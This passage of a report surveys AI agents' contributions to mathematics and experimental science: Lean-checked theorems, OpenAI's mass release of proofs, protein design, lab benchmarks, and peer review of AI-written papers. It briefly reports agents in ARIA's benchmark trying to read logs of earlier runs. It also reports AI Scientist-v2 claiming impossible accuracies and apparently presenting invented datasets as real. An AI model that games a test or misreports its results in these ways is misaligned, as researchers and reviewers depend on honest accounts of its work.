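A mathematician can check a proof step by step, regardless of who or what wrote it, whereas a reader of an experimental paper has to trust that somebody ran the experiment as described. Checking a proof therefore doesn't require the rubrics and model judges from the previous sections.

Checking a long proof by hand is slow, and people make mistakes. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check the proof. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted, so a wrong sign or a forgotten case makes the check fail.

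Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work, but AI can now do much of it. This ability to "autoformalize" proofs is changing the field, according to a November 2026 edition of *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

People still have to check that the formal theorem means what mathematicians think it means. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who carelessly formalised the claim "if the difference between two numbers is zero, they are equal" for natural numbers could therefore disprove it with 3 and 5. Lean would accept the disproof, even though it doesn't refute the claim mathematicians had in mind.

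Checking the translation into Lean is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof. OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the release lists twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each, so someone checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

### Four theorems from late 2026

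A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, as a rotation does. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is called an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The answer is no. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that builds a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

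**3SUM and shortest paths.** The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis put the exponent at 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted both with methods whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, which makes little practical difference. But computer scientists had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems can't be solved faster, and those arguments no longer hold. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

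**The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture** concerns how much of its input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question. Now proved, it implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one. It states that if a low-degree polynomial of many bits stays between 0 and 1 and its value varies appreciably, then flipping some single bit must have an appreciable effect. A quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is such a polynomial, so a classical program can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the answer is nearly settled. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system, run by the startup Physical Superintelligence on a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott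 Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists behind the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have also gone through and understood it.

**Minimum spanning trees.** A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns in a group, given the cost of each possible cable between them. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan found an algorithm whose expected running time is proportional to the number of possible cables, but it relies on random choices. On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted one that needs no randomness. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

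| Result | Source of the problem | Found the argument | Checked it | Write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspace counterexample | Open question, decades old | Internal Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers | Five-page paper signed by Claude |
| Faster 3SUM and shortest paths | Two standard hypotheses in the field | Internal Anthropic model | The two authors, in reworking the proof | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
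| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Conjecture by two computer scientists | Physical Superintelligence's system, on a non-public Anthropic model | Lean and human experts | Released by Physical Superintelligence |
| Linear-time spanning trees | Open question, decades old | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors | Khanna, Putterman and Song |

In Tian and Narayanan's terms, AI did most of the solving in all four cases. These cases don't show whether AI can formulate problems, because people had posed the questions long ago and agreed that they mattered. An agent given a famous open problem doesn't have to judge whether the answer would be interesting, a judgment that the agents in the open-ended machine-learning projects made badly.

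The human share of the later stages varies. Alman and Vassilevska Williams strengthened the result the model had given them, so the published theorem is partly theirs. "Minimal" human intervention is the spanning-tree paper's own description and could mean anything from no hints to one decisive hint. Author lists are a poor measure of AI's part, since only one of the four papers lists an AI as an author.

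Aaronson wrote on 25 November that such use of AI had become standard. He follows theoretical computer science closely, but this is his impression, not a count.

### 722 manuscripts at once

The four theorems are famous because the work on them succeeded. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026 gives a broader view. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training the model on 28 August, and that by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize.

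Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that this would cost $100 to $1,000.

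| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Listed as fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Listed as solved in special cases | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | 300, for the 719 manuscripts left after withdrawals |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within a day | 3 |
| Others repaired by 10 October | 14 |
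| Proofs published with their prompts | 10 |

The subjects range widely. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. One combinatorics paper, "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors", concerns how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. The rest mostly prove or disprove general statements, so the model did much more than search for counterexamples.

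The formal proofs cover about 42% of the release, and the repository includes a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawal of three unformalized manuscripts to one sign error. The error, which Lean would have caught, broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

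The three withdrawals and 14 repairs affected 2.4% of the manuscripts within four days. The eventual figure will probably be higher, because few people can have read many of the papers in that time. A mistake in one paper can also undermine others that rely on it. The release contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If the proof and the two results each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

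As of 10 October, no one had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, either. For some results the risk of a mismatch is small. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Before this paper, mathematicians had ruled out only a thin, narrowing part of the strip where those zeros might lie. AI helped to prove the full hypothesis a month later. The formal statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so a mistranslation is unlikely.

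Outside experts were impressed by this result. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate step that nobody had expected to see proved without the Riemann hypothesis itself. At least one follow-up paper already uses it. But it is a poor example of what one prompt can do, because OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure and a human edited the write-up for readability. The only other result obtained outside that procedure is a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

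Experts disagreed about the release as a whole. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), one mathematician says that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) summarises reactions from more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words like "overwhelming" and "surreal", and stresses how much work it takes to check the results. In Constantin's report, a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that all the results had been properly checked.

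Some of the papers are also very hard to read. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. A proof like that could be valid, and Lean could confirm it, but somebody would still have to work out why the result is true.

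In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports knowing of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all of them could do many new things with those ideas, some practical. On that view, the release leaves much of the research unfinished. OpenAI seems to partly agree, since it has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results.

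For the ten August results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, humans prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the arguments. Two months later, people were doing little of the writing either, and the complaint about unreadable papers suggests that their work on the manuscripts had been useful.

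### Problems tried without success

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model succeeds. The same ten proofs could come from trying ten problems or a thousand, and mathematicians could expect the model to solve the next problem only if it had tried ten.

OpenAI said the tokens needed to solve the ten August problems cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), who read this as the price of each solution, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. If it had tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved ten, the successful runs would have cost $2,000, but all 100 attempts would have cost $20,000.

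The October release is better in this respect because it includes the number of problems tried. The model produced something publishable for about 9% of them and a full solution for about 6%. These rates are approximate, since one published result may cover more than one problem on the original list. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. The lower rates could reflect a different list of problems rather than a worse model, since a list of problems that somebody thinks are within reach will produce a much higher rate than a list of all open problems. A success rate therefore means little without the list it is based on.

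Like the $2,000 figure, the three-hour average leaves out failed attempts. If those used as much computing on average as the successful ones, each published result took about 32 hours, not three. Failed attempts may well have taken longer, because a model can stop once it finds a proof.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that outsiders know nothing about the failure rate, the training or the procedure, including whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or repeatedly revised it after checking it in Lean. He concludes that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or might be useful only where a computer can verify the answer. The figure of 4,000 gives some of the missing information about failures, but the rest of his argument seems right. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about sciences in which no program can check an agent's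 work, and the poor results on open-ended projects suggest that the difference between mathematics and those sciences is large.

Human selection can hide failures even on a single problem. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each run has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 runs. If a mathematician reads all 20 attempts and picks out the good one, the mathematician has done a real part of the work, and a paper that mentions only the winning run will exaggerate the agent's ability. Lean can pick out the valid proof without human help, but all 20 runs still have to be paid for.

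Prompts matter for the same reason. A good hint about which technique to try might help with a proof as much as the one-sentence hint helped Claude Opus 5 in machine learning, so "a single prompt" could contain only the problem or also the key idea for the proof. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for each.

### Public lists of problems

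A public archive marks each of the many conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős as open or solved, which makes some of the failures visible. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reported in January 2026 that several had moved from open to solved within weeks, and that AI was credited with a role in many of the solutions. On 20 May, an internal OpenAI model settled a harder one, a question from 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze, the model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

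Mathematicians who log AI's contributions to these problems separate cases where the AI made progress autonomously from cases where it found relevant earlier research. An archive can list a problem as open when its solution already appears in an obscure paper, and a model that finds the paper saves people time but proves nothing new. Counting only changes from "open" to "solved" would mix the two kinds of contribution.

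The archive also lists the problems that remain unsolved, which a company's announcement doesn't. But it can't show how many people and models have tried each one, so a problem that a hundred expensive runs failed to solve looks the same as one that nobody has tried.

The First Proof exercise of February 2026 used a list of ten research problems fixed in advance, so a company couldn't quietly leave out the ones its model failed on. The mathematicians who posed the problems had answers but hadn't published them, so a model couldn't look them up. The design resembles the shadow evaluations in the previous section. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, and afterwards said it hoped to discuss a more rigorous experiment and evaluation framework with the organisers for future rounds.

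Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model solved five, its true rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Such problems may also be easier than open ones, because each is known to have a proof that somebody could find. Competitions also show where a model failed, but their problems are even less like open research. For example, everyone could see which points were missing when OpenAI reported 35 of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose questions were exercises for gifted school pupils.

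The fullest proposal for open problems comes from an independent panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI and is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. On 29 September, the panel asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing hard problems on models that outsiders can't use. The October release partly follows this advice by including an average cost, ten prompts and a public history of corrections. The same details for the about 3,600 problems without a published result would be at least as informative, because they would show which kinds of mathematics the model can't yet do.

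## What do agents do in laboratory and field science?

A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a biologist who wants to know whether a new protein works has to make it and test it. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. A contaminated sample can make a good idea look bad, and a researcher who grows a crop under the wrong settings loses the season.

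Agents already design molecules, analyse data and choose settings for experiments. But a person or a robot has to do the physical work, so the agent is often only one of several contributors to a finding.

### From a design to a protein that binds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, posted in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. One experiment aimed to make small proteins that bind to a target protein, which can be an early step towards a drug. For a target called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed how the small protein and the target might interact. It then wrote and ran code to look for suitable shapes and amino acids, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

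| Stage | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Design a three-dimensional shape to fit the target | GPT-6.2 |
| Supply the amino-acid sequence | Specialised protein models |
| Choose which designs to test | Specialised protein models |
| Make the proteins and measure binding | Onava, a protein company |

Onava detected binding in 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, and hit rates depend heavily on the target. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 hits for one of the five targets and one for another. A different choice of targets could therefore have changed the overall rate substantially.

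A second experiment tested GPT-6's ability to write sequences. The model redesigned the binding loops of six antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Starting from existing fragments made the task much easier, because the rest of each fragment stayed the same.

Neither experiment shows GPT-6 designing a new binder from start to finish without specialised models. Binding is also only one requirement for a drug, which must later be tested for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety. On a computer-scored design test, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded on 43.7% of designs and RFdiffusion on 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised answers may have affected some of its computer-scored tests.

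### Kosmos and the six months

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, works mainly with existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature before it writes a report. In one of two checks described in Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated*, scientists classified 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted, and 79.4% were supported.

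Statements this accurate are useful but still need checking. If errors were independent, a conclusion that relied on five of them would have all five right only about 32% of the time. The statements came from only three reports, so accuracy in other projects could be quite different.

The claim that Kosmos does months of work comes from its collaborators, who estimated that one run of 20 cycles was equivalent to roughly six months of their own research time. Measuring the time saved would require giving similar projects to scientists with and without Kosmos and timing both groups, including the hours spent finding the fifth of Kosmos's statements that are wrong. Some of the six months may also be work that the collaborators would never have chosen to do.

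### The A-Lab's disputed discoveries

In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, attempted the whole experimental cycle to make inorganic compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. When a recipe failed, the system chose a new one. The builders reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of continuous operation.

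Leeman and colleagues, all outside chemists, reexamined the results in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also objected that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas similar elements in real crystals often share positions at random. Many of the supposed discoveries looked to them like known materials with this kind of disorder.

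Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, cite the case as one in which claims of novelty and yield were disputed or needed correction after the system had finished. A correction changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the title of the builders' paper, removing the claim that mattered most to chemists looking for new compounds. The robots' 17 days of work remain an achievement in automation, but more syntheses would not have fixed a mistake in how the software interpreted them.

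Yin and colleagues propose that autonomous systems store each claim as a separate record, linked to the measurement behind it and to the person or system that accepted it. A chemist could then trace the claim "this compound is new" to the X-ray pattern and the rule for judging novelty, without reading thousands of log entries.

### Reading results and choosing the next experiment

OpenAI's BioBasicsBench tests how well agents interpret raw results. Its 100 tasks come from real experiments and include photographs of gels, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work, which includes failed experiments and conflicting observations.

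On a test from OpenAI, which also built both models, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In a real project, that mistake could spoil every later experiment that used the colony. In another task, Astra missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't make Astra's laboratory judgement reliable.

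Deciding what to do next seems to be harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

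The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, though a different experiment might sometimes have been just as good. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that a solver passed easily, which lowers scores. The 41% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would make acceptable choices in an ordinary laboratory, but the contrast between interpreting and choosing is still informative.

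The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tests AI agents on the whole cycle of forming and testing hypotheses, using invented worlds where remembered facts don't help. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. The paper's AI system, Albert, has three to six virtual instruments and up to 24 hours to work. One of its agents proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment.

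GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the world of cause and effect, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five. These figures use the best of three runs in each world. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong rules, so an agent that reports three true rules and ten false ones scores the same as one that reports only the three true ones, even though a working scientist would waste time on the false ones. Even so, the results are decent evidence that agents can infer unfamiliar rules from experiments when experiments are fast and cheap.

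Some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA now isolates each run. In a separate task, agents mixed 40 virtual compounds to make the best material at the lowest experimental cost. Letting them write code or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little.

### A year in a simulated greenhouse

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests agents on experiments that are slow and irreversible. An agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year and chooses six settings for each crop, such as day temperature and hours of extra light. A crop takes 180 days, so there is time for about two rounds. After planting, the agent can't change the settings and can only let the crop finish or destroy it. At the end, the agent recommends one set of settings. Its score is the average margin per square metre (harvest revenue minus costs) that those settings earn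 for two planting dates in each of three years whose weather the agent never saw.

Ding and Feng compared three cheap language models with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. It fits a model to the results so far, predicts the outcome of untried settings along with the uncertainty, and picks the settings with the largest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, new result − best result so far)

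Suppose one option would certainly improve the margin by €1, and another is equally likely to raise it by €4 or lower it by €4. The expected improvements are €1 and €2, so the method tries the risky option. A bad result uses up a trial, but the grower can still go back to the best settings found so far.

The table gives average scores on 48 sites whose crop variety, building and prices varied.

| Method | Before experiments (€/m²) | After the year (€/m²) |
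|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

The optimiser had an advantage because it started from a standard grower's setting that the models didn't get. This explains DeepSeek's result better than GLM's. DeepSeek began about €4 behind and fell less than €2 further behind during the year, while GLM began €1 behind and fell another €3 behind. In a pilot, plain Bayesian optimisation without the grower's setting did €7.30 worse than that setting alone. Knowledge of greenhouses may therefore have mattered more than the choice between a language model and an optimiser.

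The models nearly always planted all the compartments together and waited for the harvest before planting again, so measurements from growing crops couldn't influence the next planting. This doesn't seem to have hurt their results, since even the optimiser, which staggered its crops, gained nothing from those measurements. Results also didn't improve significantly when other methods made the final recommendation from the models' data. Ding and Feng conclude that the weakness is in where the models start and which experiments they try.

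Stronger models might do better. The simulated greenhouse also failed a check against outside data on temperature and humidity. There is even less evidence from actual field science, and even the agents in ReplicatorBench worked with existing data.

### Connecting agents to real instruments

Agents have controlled real equipment since at least 2023, when Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan and run chemical reactions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people prescribed the goals and tools in such demonstrations, and that a few successes can't show how often a rare accident would happen. Scripps AI Enablement describes a test with atomic force microscopes in which agents departed from their instructions. In that test, skill at answering questions about materials didn't translate into skill at operating the instrument.

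AI Scientists' Last Exam, a November 2026 test, compares how AI models perform in simulated and real experiments. Its organisers, who include Gerbrand Ceder of the A-Lab, connected seven models to two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 physical experiments. One task was to mix solutions to match a target colour, usually within 12 attempts. According to DeepTech深科技, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. With eight ingredients, none of the 54 real runs met the strict target.

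The organisers also made the equipment dispense slightly wrong amounts without telling the agent. Of the 20 runs in which this had a real effect, 12 got back to the target. Claude retested an old recipe and correctly inferred from the different result that something had changed, but it kept pooling data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency and attributed it to noise. Gemini had the best score for optimisation but did not recover in any of its three attempts.

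These results suggest that a simulator score is not a reliable forecast of laboratory performance. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by having a second agent simulate each laboratory from its real records. The tested agent can design its own experiments, and the second agent computes the readings with calculators built from those records. This is cheaper than using a robot, but it presumably depends on how well the records cover the experiments the tested agent designs.

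An agent that can run many quick physical trials has far more room for error than one with 12 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, run with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 proposed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut production costs by about 40% from the previous best.

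### Is testing now the bottleneck?

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made hypotheses abundant while testing remains slow and expensive. Many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities. Robots can help in some fields, but cells still need time to grow. The title of DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) indicates that a report from MIT and Google reaches a similar conclusion.

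One of DeepMind's examples comes from José Penadés's team at Imperial College London, which took most of a decade to work out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, DeepMind's Co-Scientist took two days to list five explanations, with the team's ranked first. Penadés could recognise it as correct because his team had already done the experiments. Another laboratory with the same list would still have had to test that explanation.

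In a second example, Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging but very weak evidence that the agent chooses better, because dividing the five drugs at random would put both that worked among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

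DeepMind stands to gain from this argument, since it develops Co-Scientist and is investing in automated laboratories. It also says that most scientists "have no shortage of ideas" and that the difficulty is knowing which to pursue. If so, the capacity to test ideas was scarce long before agents arrived, and more hypotheses won't help unless they are better. A laboratory that can test 200 proteins a month will find about 16 binders a month if 8% of them bind, whether it chooses from 1,000 designs or 300,000. It will find more only if the longer list, or a better way of choosing from it, raises the share that bind.

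The shortage of testing seems real, and the results from LabBench and SlowLab suggest that how agents choose experiments contributes to it. Agents that picked more informative experiments would learn more from existing laboratories.

### Why counting hypotheses misleads

In a project that Anthropic presented in 2026, Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, 211 went to the laboratory for testing, and 17 met the standard for binding, 机器之心 reports in *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). That is about 8% of the designs tested and one for every 18,700 produced.

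Suppose researchers on the same project had also proposed 20 designs, three of which bound, and had done all the laboratory work.

| Unit counted | Claude | Researchers | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs proposed | 318,000 | 20 | 99.99% |
| Designs tested | 211 | 20 | 91% |
| Designs that bound | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Laboratory tests carried out | 0 | 231 | 0% |

Running Claude for another 64 hours would double the number of designs without adding any results. Many of the designs may also be small variations, so the total depends on what counts as a separate idea. Even the 85% figure leaves out the choice of problem. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reviews several celebrated cases in which laboratories confirmed AI-generated hypotheses, and finds that people chose the problem and ran the physical experiments in all of them.

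The number of hypotheses tested, including those that failed, is a better measure of an agent's part in the research. It is harder to inflate because every test takes laboratory time.

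## What can the published record show about AI's part?

Papers written largely by AI have passed peer review, mainly at workshops that accept most submissions. It is much harder to tell from the published record how much of the research AI agents do, because authors rarely disclose their use of AI, and software that detects AI text can at best identify who wrote the sentences, not who did the research.

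### Papers sent to reviewers

In 2025, the builders of The AI Scientist sent three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. Two of the manuscripts fell short of acceptance. The third scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 is a weak accept, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The builders withdrew it, as they had planned from the start.

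*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) calls these manuscripts fully autonomous. Nobody edited them, but people picked the most promising material at each stage and chose which three papers to submit. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, alongside others and at a greater total cost. But the one-in-three success rate applies to the papers people selected, not to everything the system wrote.

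Other ICLR workshops that year accepted three of four papers by Carl, an agent from the startup Autoscience. The amount of human input varied between papers, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. An improved Carl then wrote a full-length workshop paper. Autoscience said people edited only the paper's citations and formatting (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl...*).

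Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a top conference on language processing. Its final score was in the top 8.2%, well within the 21.3% of submissions that ACL had accepted the year before. *Zochi publishes a paper*, a copy of Intology's announcement, says that people gave Zochi only a general topic, new ways to get around a language model's safeguards. People also made the figures, checked all the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers. The checking matters because agents working on open-ended projects often fail to catch their own errors.

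ICLR's main conference did not allow purely AI-written papers in 2026, according to its senior workshop chair, Yanan Sui, in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Rules like this push openly AI-written work towards workshops and special events. They also make it more likely that a paper accepted in 2026 was a joint effort, or that its authors did not disclose the AI's part. Lange and colleagues had a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation accepted as a main-conference talk at ALIFE 2026. Their agents automated parts of the research, and people then thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript. Lange and colleagues describe the paper as the work of human researchers who used the agent system as a tool.

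To test what a journal would catch, IEEE Spectrum reporter Benjamin Skuse arranged for an editor at IEEE Access to screen two AI-written manuscripts on optics, neither of which reached peer review, as 林 (2026) recounts in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*. Free chatbots wrote the first, which described research that nobody had done, and integrity software flagged 12 invented references. For the second, an agent system called FARS ran actual computations. Skuse deleted the text disclosing the system and put his own name on the paper. The editor found no invented references in it, but noticed meaningless chart labels that the software had missed. She said the journal would reject the paper for citing so many preprints.

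### How much does an acceptance prove?

The value of an acceptance depends on how hard the venue is to get into. The table gives the chance that average submissions to each venue would do at least as well as the AI papers did, assuming each paper is accepted or rejected independently of the others.

| System | Share the venue accepts | AI papers accepted | Chance for average submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
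| The AI Scientist | 70% | 1 of 3 | 97% |
| Carl, first four papers | About 65% | 3 of 4 | 56% |
| Zochi | About 21% | 1 of 1 | 21% |

The AI Scientist's result is what one would expect from papers somewhat below the workshop's average. Its builders judged that none of its three papers would have met the main conference's standard, where 32% of submissions were accepted. According to DW, Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, told the Science Media Center Germany that not all scientists would count the workshop paper as peer-reviewed. Zochi's paper is the strongest evidence of the three cases, though people did more to prepare and defend it.

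Peer review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS compared the decisions of two committees on the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. In the 2021 figures that Yamada and colleagues use, the committees agreed on 73% of papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5%, mostly because both would reject the same papers. In 2021, the other committee rejected 52% of the papers that one committee accepted, and accepted 17% of the papers that one committee rejected. At that rate, someone who submitted four rejected papers to another committee would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted.

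As with the solved mathematics problems, acceptances mean little without the number of attempts. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025. If each of a company's papers has a 25% chance, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is:

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − 0.75ⁿ

This comes to 58% for three papers, 76% for five and 94% for ten. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's builders, puts its cost at around $140 per paper, so ten papers would cost about $1,400.

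Yamada and colleagues avoided this problem by submitting to a single venue and reporting all three results. Intology says it submitted only one paper, because it considered that one valuable enough. That rules out hidden rejections, but Intology could still have chosen the paper from many drafts.

Reviewers who see only the paper can also miss serious faults. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues tested AI Scientist-v2 and another research agent. AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported 95% or 100% accuracy on a dataset that the testers had made too noisy for such scores to be possible. Both systems seemed at times to invent a dataset and then present the results as if they came from the real one. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) notes that the testers needed the logs and code to detect such failures.

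AI may also write some of the peer reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI detectors, that about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Some AI-written papers may therefore have been accepted partly because of reviews that AI also wrote.

### A conference for AI authors

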